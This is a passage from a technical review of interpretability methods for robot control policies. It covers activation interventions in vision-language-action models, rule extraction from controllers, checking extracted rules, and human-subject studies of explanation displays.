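| $\pi_{0.5}$, vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, features that changed at key moments mattered more than features that were merely strong, but they were not specific to the task in which they were found. In a separate test, removing a feature lowered success by 17.8 percentage points on the task used to select it and by 17.3 points on a different task. If a plot showed such a feature switching on exactly when the robot grasps a particular mug, a viewer could easily mistake it for a "mug" feature.

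The near-zero effect in the vision-language part is probably due to duplicated information. When Jin and colleagues removed 16 random features at once from its first layer, success on one group of tasks fell from 97.8% to 8.0%. Doing the same at layer 16 had almost no effect, perhaps because the action expert had already received the relevant information from earlier layers.

The collapse in the action expert can be explained by the size of the edit. This size is proportional to $z_i$, so removing a strong feature changes the activations much more than removing a weak one. Jin and colleagues tested this at the last layer with a milder edit ($\alpha = 0.6$), which they compared with pushes of equal size in other directions. The success rate was 99.0% without an edit, 77.0% with the selected feature weakened, 79.5% with a push along a principal component selected by the same kind of ranking,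 and 89.0% with a push along a random direction. Weakening the feature therefore reduced success more than a random push did, but hardly more than a push along a principal component.

A robot's movement can also change without affecting its success rate. In one bowl-placing task, strengthening a feature by half raised the bowl 7.2 centimetres higher than usual, and all 20 attempts still succeeded. In another task, a randomly chosen feature raised the bowl by 6.1 centimetres. Jin and colleagues then found that a feature that increased lift could not produce lifting under an unrelated instruction; it could only adjust a movement already under way.

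Jin and colleagues also tried the method on a real Mobile ALOHA arm, which was instructed to approach either red or yellow chips. Weakening selected features in the last layer of the action expert left the gripper further from the requested chips, while the results for earlier layers were noisier. The edits did not reliably control which colour the arm approached. They kept the edits small because strong ones could cause large, sudden movements and endanger people nearby.

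### Inserting another task's activations

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, copied activations between whole tasks. They recorded $\pi_{0.5}$ performing task A, then replayed its activations, moment by moment, into the action expert while the robot was looking at the scene for task B. To score the result, they compared each inserted run's action $a_t$ with the actions in the two original runs:

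$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B).$$

The cosine is 1 when two actions point the same way. Excluding near-ties, where $\Delta_t$ lay between −0.05 and 0.05, the inserted run was closer to task A in 99.6% of comparisons from 1,968 episodes. It completed task B only 2.6% of the time.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the model stores "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace, and that these explain why VLAs fail when objects move by a few centimetres. The 99.6% figure is much weaker evidence for this than it appears. They overwrote the action expert's last two layers at all the positions that produce actions, so almost no computation remained between the copy and the output. The robot was bound to repeat the movements from task A, whatever the camera showed. The insertion confirms that the last layer determines the action, which we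 already knew from the network's structure.

The same problem affects the test on a physical UR10e arm. When Grant and colleagues inserted activations recorded during one task, the arm performed that task instead of the requested one in all 26 runs with the tasks paired one way, and in 18 of 26 with the tasks swapped. It never did so without insertion. They then moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs with insertion, the arm went to the object's old position, sometimes closing its gripper on empty air. Without insertion, the policy followed the object to its new position.

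Comparisons between models are also hard to interpret. The rate for SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, was only 52.1%, which Grant and colleagues attribute to the way its vision-language and action parts alternate. But in SmolVLA they could replace only part of what each layer passed on, so some information from task B survived. The 52.1% also combines a rate of 78.6% for insertion into the action expert with one of 25.6% for insertion into the vision-language part. The rate also depends on the measure used. For another model, GR00T N1.5, task A prevailed in 57.0% of comparisons of actions but only 6.7% of comparisons of gripper velocity.

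Partial insertions leave more of the behavior to be computed by the network itself. In SmolVLA, inserting activations into the action expert sent the arm to the wrong places, while inserting them into the vision-language part made the arm stall. In another experiment, changing the vision-language activations at the positions of the instruction restored the right goal in four of five models that had received no instruction. Random changes and changes taken from the wrong task did not restore it. This is good evidence that activations at those positions can determine the goal.

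Grant and colleagues applied linear discriminant analysis, which some plots use to choose axes that separate groups, to the last layer of $\pi_{0.5}$'s action expert. The directions it found identified which of four tasks the robot was doing with 71.9% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. When they copied only the 20 most relevant of the layer's 1,024 numbers from one task into another, the robot kept doing its own task, with 100% success in three of five task pairs and 67% in a fourth. Copying all 1,024 numbers made it fail completely in four of the five pairs.

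This result does not show that the 20 numbers identify the task without helping to choose the movement. Copying the 15 numbers most closely tied to the direction of movement also left the robot's success largely intact, so 2% of the layer may be too small a part to alter the behaviour. For a null result to be useful, a comparison intervention of similar size must change what the robot does.

### Activations outside the normal range

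An intervention may create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. The robot's response to it might then be an accident, in the way that a machine may jerk when someone crosses two of its wires. Length is a poor measure of how unusual a combination is. A better one is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(\tilde h) = \sqrt{(\tilde h - \bar h)^\top C^{-1} (\tilde h - \bar h)},$$

which uses the mean $\bar h$ and covariance matrix $C$ of normal recordings to measure distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. In the imaginary braking robot, the first unit has a standard deviation of 3 and the braking unit has one of 0.1. Starting from the mean, a push of size 1 on the first unit gives $D = 0.33$, which is ordinary. The same push on the braking unit gives $D = 10$, far outside anything the network has seen.

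This objection therefore applies less to pushes along the leading principal components than to pushes of the same size in other directions. In the ANYmal study, pushes had the greatest effect in the directions where activations normally vary most. If the robot were merely reacting to strange activations, we would expect pushes in those directions to have the least effect.

Grant and colleagues measured the distances for their insertions. At one layer of $\pi_{0.5}$'s action expert, the average distance was 18.0 for normal samples and 46.9 for inserted ones, and only 0.4% of the inserted samples fell within the range that covered 95% of normal ones. The gap arose partly because the reference recordings did not include the tasks that supplied the inserted activations. Adding those tasks narrowed the gap, with averages of 20.0 for normal samples and 32.9 for inserted ones.

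As a control, the researchers replaced the copied activations with random ones of the same overall size, which were at least as far from normal. In 200 simulated episodes, the robot's actions were closer to task A 45.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. On the physical arm, random activations led to task A in 1 of 48 runs. So unusual activations do not by themselves produce a coherent version of another task. But the control can't show that the network processes the copied activations as it would in normal operation.

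A disturbance that lasts a whole rollout can also gradually carry the robot into unfamiliar situations. Jin and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks, using only starting positions from which the unmodified policy had succeeded. Removing one feature throughout the run cut the success rate to 16.7%. The rate was 71.1% when they removed it for 30 time steps near the end, compared with 91.7% when they removed a random feature for the last 30 steps. Removing the original feature for only the last 10 steps gave 83.9%, while removing it for 30 steps earlier in the run, when it was strongest, gave 58.3%. Accumulated drift probably explains much of the near-total failure in the longer tests, but not all of it, since short removals also reduced success.

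Changing the sensor input or the instruction avoids most of the problem, because the network then computes the altered activations itself and they are at least consistent with one another.

### Encoded information and used information

A hidden layer encodes a fact if an outside observer could work it out from the activations, but the policy uses that fact only if changing how the layer represents it changes the action. Suppose a layer encodes which object the instruction names along a direction $u$. A small change $\varepsilon u$ then changes the action by about $\varepsilon J(h)\,u$, where $g$ maps the layer's activations to the action and $J(h)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $g$ at the current activations. If $J(h)\,u = 0$, small changes along $u$ have almost no effect on the action, even if the plot separates the objects perfectly.

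The last hidden layer of a controller for a robot with two motors can easily encode information that the policy doesn't use. Many directions in that layer don't affect the motors, yet a plot along any of them could still show clean, meaningful clusters. Encoded information may be enough for a device that predicts failures from hidden activations, but explaining why the robot acted requires information that the policy used.

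Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, provide the clearest test of this distinction for a two-dimensional plot. They took ten simulated scenes from LIBERO, each containing six objects, and asked the robot to pick up each object in turn and put it in a basket, for a total of 60 combinations of scene and target. Within each scene, the objects and the robot always started in the same positions, and only the name of the target changed. Training had paired each scene with one of its objects, although every object appeared somewhere in the training tasks.

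For each combination, Jiang and colleagues averaged $\pi_{0.5}$'s activations over the words of the instruction and plotted the averages with UMAP. Before fine-tuning on LIBERO, the points clustered by target in every layer they inspected. After fine-tuning, the points still clustered by target in the first layer, but they clustered by scene in the middle layers. In the last layer they were more scattered, with some grouping by target.

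The first layer's plot separates milk from ketchup, but this does not mean that the policy uses the distinction to choose an object. When the instruction named a different object from the one in training, $\pi_{0.5}$ went for the original object in 86.5% of trials and the requested one in 13.0%. Across the four models in the study, the share that went to the original object ranged from 86.5% to 98.3%. On a real robot, $\pi_{0.5}$ approached the original object in 80.8% of trials and the requested one in 10.8%.

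Plots of the middle layers can mislead in the opposite way, by hiding information that is still in the activations. Jiang and colleagues trained a linear probe, which predicts a fact from a weighted sum of the activations, and it identified the target almost perfectly in new examples. The plots grouped the points by scene because UMAP arranged them by the larger differences between scenes. The probe's success is not very surprising, because the activations came from the words of the instruction, one of which named the target.

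This experiment changes the instruction rather than directly changing the activations, so it largely avoids the objection about states that the network never visits, although a familiar scene combined with a new target is still unusual for the model. The experiment also can't show where information about the target stops having an effect. Jiang and colleagues found that the instruction contributed less than the camera images to the calculation of actions, and that in one example the model's attention stayed on the tomato sauce after the instruction changed to BBQ sauce. They do not claim that either finding explains the failure.

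$\pi_{0.5}$ relies on language more in some tasks than in others. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced its success from 98.0% to 11.7% in the LIBERO tasks that vary the goal, but only from 98.2% to 64.9% in those that vary the object. Grant and colleagues found a similar difference with an empty instruction. They attribute it to how much the scene reveals about the task, since the goal tasks share a scene and the robot needs the instruction to know what to do. Whether a policy uses a piece of information can therefore change from one situation to the next, so researchers need to repeat a successful intervention in other scenes before using it to support a general claim about the plot.

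## Rule extraction from controllers compared with plots

Readers of a plot have to work out what the controller will do. A rule such as "if there is an obstacle on the left and none on the right, turn right" predicts an action that anyone can compare with the network's own. Extracted rules that match the network exactly can be far too long to read, while shorter ones can be wrong, and much of the research seeks a compromise between accuracy and length.

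### Rules from units and rules from behaviour

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers, the earliest from 1988, and sorts the methods into two main families. Decompositional methods find the inputs that switch on each hidden and output unit, then combine these findings into rules that run from sensors to action. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its inputs and outputs. Hybrid methods analyse the units but only produce rules from inputs to outputs.

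For example, a decompositional method might analyse a hidden unit that has three yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, with weights 2, 1 and 1, and that switches on when the weighted total exceeds 2.5. This happens exactly when $x_1$ and at least one of the other inputs are on, so the unit becomes the rule "$x_1$ and ($x_2$ or $x_3$)". Checking every combination is easy with three inputs, but twenty inputs have more than a million combinations. Decompositional methods also assume that hidden units are either on or off after training. In most robot controllers the activations vary continuously, so someone first has to divide them into ranges.

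Pedagogical methods avoid that problem because they ignore the hidden layers, but this also means they can't explain how a hidden layer is organised. Two networks that always choose the same actions can have very different activation plots, yet a pedagogical method would have no basis for extracting different rules from them.

### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity measures how well the rules imitate the network. Write $\pi(s)$ for the network's action in state $s$ and $\rho(s)$ for the action that the rules predict. If the robot chooses from a list of actions, fidelity over $N$ states is the share of them in which the two agree:

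$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\rho(s_i) = \pi(s_i)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Motor torques and other continuous commands will seldom agree exactly, so researchers often use the coefficient of determination instead:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i) - \rho(s_i)\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i) - \bar\pi\rVert^2}.$$

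Here $\bar\pi$ is the network's average action. Perfect rules give $R^2 = 1$, and always predicting the average gives 0. Neither measure depends on whether the action was good, so rules that faithfully reproduce a network that drives into walls still score well.

A high average fidelity can hide the errors that matter. The imaginary braking robot brakes in about 2.3% of states, so the single rule "never brake" has a fidelity of 97.7%. For a robot that acts fifty times a second, even a fidelity of 98% means one wrong action per second on average. Fidelity also depends on which states are averaged, and rules that do well on ordinary runs may fail near a collision.

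A plot's fidelity can be measured only once someone specifies how to predict actions from it. One simple way is to place a new moment on the plot and predict the most common action among its nearest neighbours. On the braking robot's PCA plot, that prediction would almost always be "don't brake", so the plot would also score about 97.7%. The coloured plane of a controller with a built-in two-dimensional layer does much better, because it shows the controller's action at every point.

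### Proving a rule with intervals

In the early 1990s, most rule-extraction methods worked only for networks with on-or-off units. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Networks with Distributed Representations* (1994) describes validity-interval analysis, a method for networks with real-valued activations in which no single unit stands for one concept. The method assigns each unit a range of possible activations and checks whether the ranges are compatible with one another. Thrun tested it on a robot arm.

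The wheeled robot with three sensors is simple enough to work through by hand. Its hidden units are $h_1 = l - r$ and $h_2 = c$, and its turn rate is $2h_1$. Suppose we want to prove the rule "if $l$ is at least 0.7 and $r$ is at most 0.2, the turn rate is at least 1".

1. Set the input ranges to match the rule's condition, so that $l$ lies in $[0.7, 1]$ and $r$ in $[0, 0.2]$. The front sensor $c$ can take any value.
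2. Assume that the rule is false, which means that the turn rate is below 1.
3. Work forwards. The smallest possible $h_1$ is $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$ and the largest is 1.
4. Work backwards. A turn rate below 1 requires $h_1$ to be below 0.5.
5. Compare the ranges. No value of $h_1$ satisfies both, so no state can break the rule.

In a deeper network, the forward and backward steps repeat, narrowing the ranges until two of them conflict or nothing changes. The proof covers infinitely many states, including ones the robot has never been in, so no recording of rollouts, however long, could establish the same result.

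The weakness is that separate ranges don't capture how units vary together. If two hidden units both equal $l$ and the output is the difference between them, the output is zero, but a single forward pass gives it a range of −1 to 1. The backward steps remove some of this excess range, though in general not all of it. The method can therefore prove a rule by finding a conflict, but if it finds none, the rule may be either true or false.

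The same check can also find rules if we start from one recorded state and widen the ranges around it until the proof fails. For the wheeled robot, the turn rate is at least 1 when $l - r \ge 0.5$, and these states form a triangle in the square of possible $l$ and $r$. Each rule covers a rectangle, so no finite set of rules can cover the triangle exactly.

### Fitting a tree to the states it visits

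A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is $c$ above 0.4?", until it reaches a leaf that gives an action. The obvious way to fit one is to record states and actions while the network controls the robot, then train the tree on them. But when the tree controls the robot itself, a small mistake takes the robot into a state that the network would never have reached, where the tree has no training data and is likely to make a bigger mistake.

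VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, deals with this problem by training on the states that the tree itself visits:

1. Run the network and fit a first tree to its states and actions.
2. Let the tree control the robot and record the states it reaches.
3. Compute what the network would have done in each of those states, and add these examples to the training data.
4. Draw a training sample that favours states where a wrong action would be costly, and fit a new tree.
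5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the tree that performs best.

The weight in step 4 is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward expected after action $a$, and $V(s)$ is the total expected if the robot acts as the network would. If braking in front of a wall leads to 5 points and driving on leads to −100, the weight is 105. On open floor, where the best and worst actions might lead to 10 and 9 points, it is 1. The sample then contains the first state 105 times as often as the second. Such a tree may agree with the network less often overall than an ordinary one, and still crash less.

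VIPER needs a list of actions to compare and an estimate of each one's value. Logemann and Veith, in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, point out that a tree fitted to samples covers only behaviour that has occurred, with no guarantee for anything else, and that it grows as the policy and its inputs become more complex. Some later researchers turned to "soft" trees, which take up less space.

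### How many rules the wheeled robot needs

Growth is a problem even for the wheeled robot. Suppose we want a tree that gives the robot's turn rate, $2(l - r)$, to within 0.1. Each test compares one sensor with a threshold, so each leaf covers a rectangle in the square of possible $l$ and $r$ and predicts a constant turn rate there. Over a rectangle with sides $a$ and $b$, the true turn rate varies by $2(a + b)$. The best constant is halfway between the extremes, so its largest error is $a + b$.

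We therefore need $a + b \le 0.1$. The largest rectangle that satisfies this is a square with sides of 0.05 and an area of 0.0025, so the tree needs at least

$$\frac{1}{0.0025} = 400 \text{ leaves}.$$

A grid of 20 by 20 squares reaches this minimum of 400 leaves. For an error of at most 0.01, the minimum is 40,000. If the tree can test the difference $l - r$ instead of one sensor at a time, it needs 20 leaves instead of 400, because the turn rate depends only on that difference.

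Two linear rules describe the robot exactly:

$$\text{turn} = 2(l - r), \qquad \text{speed} = 1 - c.$$

The corridor hazard is visible in the rules but not in the two-dimensional plot. Equal nearness on the two sides cancels in the first rule, and the second doesn't include $l$ or $r$, so nothing beside the robot can slow it down. The 400-leaf tree also contains the hazard, but it is spread over the 20 leaves along the diagonal where $l$ and $r$ are nearly equal.

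### Exact rules for larger networks

Real controllers are not linear, but many consist of linear pieces because they use ReLUs, the units that replace negative totals with zero. If we know which units are positive in a network with one hidden layer, we can write the action as

$$a = W_2 D (W_1 s + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the added constants, and $D$ is a table with a 1 on its diagonal for each positive unit and a 0 for each of the others. For a fixed $D$, this is one linear formula. Logemann and Veith use this to convert a network into a tree with perfect fidelity. Each test asks whether a unit's total is positive, and each leaf holds the linear formula for that combination of answers. Their algorithm uses linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities, to remove branches that no input can reach.

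Unlike a fitted tree, this one is right in every state, including those the robot has never visited. But it can be enormous. With $d$ sensor readings, a first layer of $n$ units can divide the possible readings into as many as

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n}{k}$$

regions. For 256 units and 3 sensors, the maximum is about 2.8 million. With 17 sensor readings, which is the number a common simulated running robot has, it is about $1.5 \times 10^{26}$. Few networks will come near these limits, but even a tiny fraction of the second number would be too many rules to read.

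Logemann and Veith therefore also simplify the regions for human readers. They fit the largest possible box inside each region, which gives each sensor its own simple range. In an example they draw, the box covers only 59.4% of its region, and the reader has no rule for the rest.

### What the hardness of checking rules out

Rules found by fitting or guessing may be false, so they need to be checked against the network. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that this problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A single state that breaks a rule is enough to refute it, and running the network on that state is quick. But no known method can efficiently confirm a true rule for every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

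The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each input stands for one yes-or-no variable, and the network outputs 1 only if the inputs satisfy every condition in the puzzle. The rule "the output always stays below 1" is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. An efficient method for checking rules could therefore also recognise unsolvable puzzles of this kind, and mathematicians have sought an efficient way to do that for decades.

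This result concerns the worst case over all networks and rules, so it doesn't rule out proving a particular rule about a particular controller, like the one proved for the wheeled robot in five short steps of interval analysis. The region counts also suggest that the number of sensors matters a great deal, since a computer could go through 2.8 million regions one by one, but not $10^{26}$. Testing for counterexamples is still useful too, although failing to find one doesn't prove the rule.

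Another way around the problem is to let the extracted tree control the robot. The tree then no longer serves to explain the network, but nobody has to prove that the two agree. A tree with constant leaves can be checked just by going through its leaves. The main purpose of VIPER was to produce a controller that could be verified.

Claims about plots can be equally hard to check. Suppose a controller has a two-unit layer, and someone claims that every state with a nearby obstacle lands in the part of the plane where the robot brakes. This is a rule whose output is the point on the plane, so Wurm's result applies to it. The result also applies to claims about a PCA plot, since PCA only adds a linear step. We can't properly state a claim about every state for a standard t-SNE plot, because t-SNE defines no position for states outside the recording.

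Wurm also proved a limit on what rules can express. Suppose each rule's conclusion restricts the outputs without referring to the inputs, as in "turn rate between 0.9 and 1.1". If a finite set of such rules determines the output for every input, the network must be constant, because a network with a slope somewhere can be changed slightly within a small region without breaking any of the rules. The limit does not apply to the rule "turn $= 2(l - r)$", because its conclusion refers to the sensors. It also does not apply to a controller that chooses from a list of actions, because the controller's output changes in jumps.

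### Rules for hidden neurons

Most extracted rules describe a controller's behaviour, but some recent work on robots has applied decision trees to the hidden layers that activation plots show. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) trained one tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the robot's physical state, such as its joint angles and speeds. Each path through the tree is a rule that describes when the neuron's activation falls within a certain range. A second small model predicts the path from the activation, so that someone can monitor the neuron on a running robot whose true state is unknown.

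One rule-extraction study compared six network designs on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, running with HalfCheetah (a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane), and steering a car by camera. On HalfCheetah, the neural circuit policy, a recurrent design inspired by a worm's nervous system, had the shortest rules. Its neurons needed an average of 3.94 rules each, with 2.08 conditions per rule. The other five designs needed between 5.62 and 6.00 rules per neuron, with about 2.5 conditions each. On the driving task, another recurrent design had slightly shorter rules than the neural circuit policy.

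One HalfCheetah neuron followed the phases of the gait, and another was most active when a foot touched the ground too early or the robot was about to flip forwards. A neuron like the second could be a useful warning signal. The counts measure only how much there is to read, not how well the trees predict the activations. The rules describe what a neuron responds to, but they don't show whether the policy uses that neuron.

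Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, looked for structure over longer periods. Their method learns a state machine, a diagram of stages such as "reach", "grasp" and "align" with arrows for the possible transitions. An encoder, the part of a network that processes camera images and arm positions, computes features at each moment. The method groups similar features into symbols, and a recurrent network summarises the history of symbols and actions. Histories with similar summaries become one stage. The state machine describes an existing policy's hidden activations if the encoder comes from that policy, but it describes the demonstrations if the encoder is a separate image encoder trained on them.

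Each transition in the machine stores the average action that the robot took there. Pan and colleagues then train a second network that corrects this average, so the robot performs

$$a = a_{\text{average}} + \text{correction}.$$

On a simulated peg-insertion task, an existing policy succeeded 86.7% of the time and the new controller built from its encoder 85.6%. On a real arm, a version with a separate image encoder stacked Lego bricks in 88% of attempts, compared with 59% for the vision-language-action model $\pi_{0.5}$.

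These figures measure how often the new controller succeeds, not its fidelity to the original, and the new controller includes a neural correction that nobody can read. Pan and colleagues report that the average actions in their best machine were not very accurate, which they take as a sign that it captured a coarse intention instead of memorising individual runs. In a simplified Lego task, the machine branched after the grasp, but the correction network guided the choice between the two paths. The diagram therefore shows which stages can follow, but not why the controller enters one instead of the other. Different encoders also produced different machines for the same task.

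### Rules for whole runs and phases of movement

Other recent methods use only the robot's trajectory. Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, describe a policy with a formula in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with "eventually" ($\mathbf{F}$) and "always" ($\mathbf{G}$). For a simulated robot that had to reach a goal while another vehicle chased it, the most common result, in seven of ten fits, was

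$$\mathbf{F}(\text{robot at the goal}) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}(\text{not touching the chaser}).$$

This short formula describes both the task and the main danger. The method finds it by comparing 500 runs of the trained policy with 500 runs of a policy that moves at random. Across seven scenarios, the formulas distinguished the two kinds of run with 87% to 99% accuracy.

That accuracy doesn't measure how well the formula matches the robot's actions. A robot that passes the chaser on the left and one that passes it on the right satisfy the same formula, so the formula can't predict which way the robot will turn. Almost any competent controller would also produce movement that looks different from random movement. In another task, a robot arm had to push a block without disturbing an obstacle, and the formula left out the condition that the gripper must not touch the obstacle. Yuasa and colleagues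 suggest that this happened because the recorded runs contained too few such contacts. The formula was short partly because it lacked this safety rule, and a reader who didn't already know the task could not have noticed the omission.

Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, come closest to using a plot and rules on the same controller. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units to run HalfCheetah and recorded 5,000 time steps. UMAP reduced the robot's 17 state readings to a point on a plane, and a clustering method divided the plane into phases. To choose the number of phases between 2 and 20, they minimised the uncertainty about which phase comes next:

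$$H = -\sum_i p(i) \sum_j p(j \mid i) \log p(j \mid i).$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of time steps in phase $i$, and $p(j \mid i)$ is the share of those steps that are followed by phase $j$. The measure was lowest with ten phases, which matched visible parts of the movement, such as landing on the front leg. A single phase covering every time step would have no uncertainty, so a low value alone isn't evidence of phases.

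Within each phase, they fitted an additive model to the network's torques:

$$a = b + \sum_i f_i(s_i).$$

Each $f_i$ is a curve that gives the contribution of one sensor reading, and $b$ is a constant. Someone can read the curves one at a time, so the model is simpler than a tree with hundreds of leaves, and it is more flexible than a linear rule. $R^2$ ranged from 0.61 to 0.90 across the phases. It was lowest when the front leg hits the ground, where the typical error is 62% of the torque's standard deviation in that phase. Yasui and colleagues attribute the low value to rapid changes on impact and argue that an explanation doesn't need to reproduce every torque. However, a small error at ground contact can make a robot fall.

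One phase led to two different phases almost equally often (276 and 244 times). When Yasui and colleagues fitted separate models to the two cases, the body's rotation speed contributed more before one transition than before the other. They conclude that the policy switches its behaviour according to the rotation. However, they sorted the states by which phase came next, and a body rotating quickly will land differently whatever the motors do.

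They also say the policy has acquired the phases internally. But their plot shows the robot's physical states, and the additive models relate these states to actions, so neither includes hidden activations. Running would produce repeating phases in the body's movement however the network worked. Plotting the same network's hidden layers would show whether its activations separate at the same boundaries.

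### Choosing between rules and plots

For robots with cameras, plots have a practical advantage over rules. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and readers could not interpret a rule about individual pixels. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote the rules for their car in terms of its distance from the lane centre and its heading, which the simulator supplied. This makes the rules readable but limits their fidelity. If the car steers differently when there is a shadow on the road, it can act differently at two moments with the same distance and heading, and no rule based on those two numbers can be right about both. Reducing the image to these variables is a projection and loses information as a plot does, but readers can see from the variables' names what the rules take into account.

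A plot needs no such list of variables, but its reader has to work out what each cluster means. Rules require most of the work in advance, when someone chooses the variables, and the remaining effort depends on the number of rules. At five seconds a leaf, the wheeled robot's tree would take 33 minutes to read, while the two linear rules take a few seconds. A plot takes up the same space whether the controller is simple or complicated, so readers can easily underestimate how much it leaves out.

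The two methods can also work together. Zahavy and colleagues turned the clusters on their t-SNE maps into a flow chart for game-playing agents, and a cluster can also suggest a rule. If all the points in one cluster come from moments when an obstacle was on the left, we can state that as a rule and test it on new runs. If the rule is false, the test will produce a definite counterexample, whereas another plot may show only a slightly different cluster.

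Wang and colleagues also drew two-dimensional plots beside some of their trees, with the robot's physical state on the axes and a neuron's activation as the colour. Neither they nor Yasui and colleagues measured whether the plots or the rules gave better predictions. A fair test would build both from the same rollouts of one controller, then use them to predict its actions in new rollouts. The plot's predictions would come from the nearest neighbours. The test should limit the number of rules to what a person could read in the time they would spend on the plot. It should also report errors near collisions and falls separately, because the rule "never brake" would otherwise score very well.

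## Studies of what people learn from the explanations

A person may learn nothing from a plot even if a computer can predict the robot's actions from the nearest neighbours on it. Only studies with participants can show whether people learn from these plots, and such studies are scarce. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers who explain learned policies routinely leave people out of their evaluations, and that those who include them usually record only their opinions.

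### Liking, feeling informed and predicting

Studies often do not distinguish between people liking an explanation, feeling that they understand the robot, and being able to predict what it will do.

Ratings are a good measure of liking, since only the person giving the rating can say what they like. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, asked people whether their system would be pleasant to use. Ratings can also measure whether people feel they understand a robot. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example "I could tell what the robot had learned", but someone can agree with this statement and still be wrong about what it had learned.

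Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people predict a robot's behavior by stopping a recording, asking what the robot will do next, and comparing the answer with what it did. They also need a group that sees the recording without the explanation, because people can often guess a robot's next move just by watching it. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classifies this measure as subjective assessment because people supply the answers. That seems wrong, since the answers are checked against what the robot actually did.

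A study should report both the share of failures that people foresee and the share of successes that they mistake for failures, because overall accuracy can be misleading when failures are rare. If a robot fails in 10 of 100 recordings, someone who always predicts success is right 90% of the time. Someone who foresees 8 of the 10 failures but raises 9 false alarms is right only 89% of the time, yet would be a far better supervisor.

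### Ratings of clusters and trajectory plots

Zhang and colleagues, who attached a two-dimensional branch to a game-playing network, paid 15 people to evaluate the resulting clusters. Each person evaluated clusters from two of the three games, so each game got ten evaluations. The researchers cut recorded episodes into clips wherever the agent moved from one cluster to another, then showed the clips grouped by cluster. The evaluators rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives mean scores and standard errors.

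| Statement | Jumper | FruitBot | Ninja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cluster's clips show the same skill | 4.24 ± 0.15 | 4.10 ± 0.11 | 4.30 ± 0.15 |
| The clips match the description given | 4.36 ± 0.16 | 4.16 ± 0.11 | 4.20 ± 0.17 |
| The skills help in understanding the game and the AI's decisions | 4.50 ± 0.22 | 4.10 ± 0.18 | 4.20 ± 0.20 |

The evaluators judged video clips, so these scores don't establish that anyone can read the plot. They are better evidence that the clusters contain recognisable behaviour, but the study didn't include a comparison with clips grouped by the agent's action or by how similar the raw images look, which might have scored just as well. The evaluators also received a written description of each skill, which makes it easier to see a pattern in the clips. The last statement covers both the game and the AI, so someone who had only learned how the game works could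 reasonably agree with it.

In *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) gave people a plot that simplifies an agent's run into a few major game states joined by arrows, with a slider below that shows the same states in order. The positions of the states come from a separate network that compresses the game images, so the plot contains no hidden activations of the agent. They note that Zahavy and colleagues, who made the t-SNE maps of Atari agents, presented case studies but never tested the maps with users.

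The pilot study had nine participants with a background in computer science but no expertise in reinforcement learning. They watched an animation of a game and picked the matching run out of six, using either the simplified plots or plain animations of the six runs. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two displays in any of the five games. Takagi and colleagues call the displays comparable, but with nine answers per display in each game, their test could have detected only a gap of at least five correct answers. Most participants still called the new interface useful. They used the slider more than the map, and one saw no purpose in the map.

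The task also didn't require participants to predict what the agent would do in a new situation. They had already seen the animation they were trying to match, so they could succeed by comparing pictures.

### Highlighting what a navigating robot responds to

In the virtual-reality study *Immersive Explainability* by de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025), 24 participants wore a headset and watched a simulated robot drive between obstacles towards a goal. The explanations appeared within the scene. In some scenes, white outlines marked the objects that most affected the robot's speed. In others, participants saw the rays of the robot's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A third kind of scene had both displays, and a fourth had neither. Every participant saw 12 scenes of each kind.

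The outlines came from the gradient of the robot's forward speed with respect to its distance readings, which measures how much a small change in each reading would alter the speed. The researchers dropped the plus and minus signs and rescaled the results at each moment:

$$g_i^* = \frac{|g_i| - \min_j |g_j|}{\max_j |g_j| - \min_j |g_j|}.$$

After this step the largest score is always 1, even if the robot is barely responding to anything. The scores also leave out steering, so an object that makes the robot swerve without slowing down may get only a thin outline.

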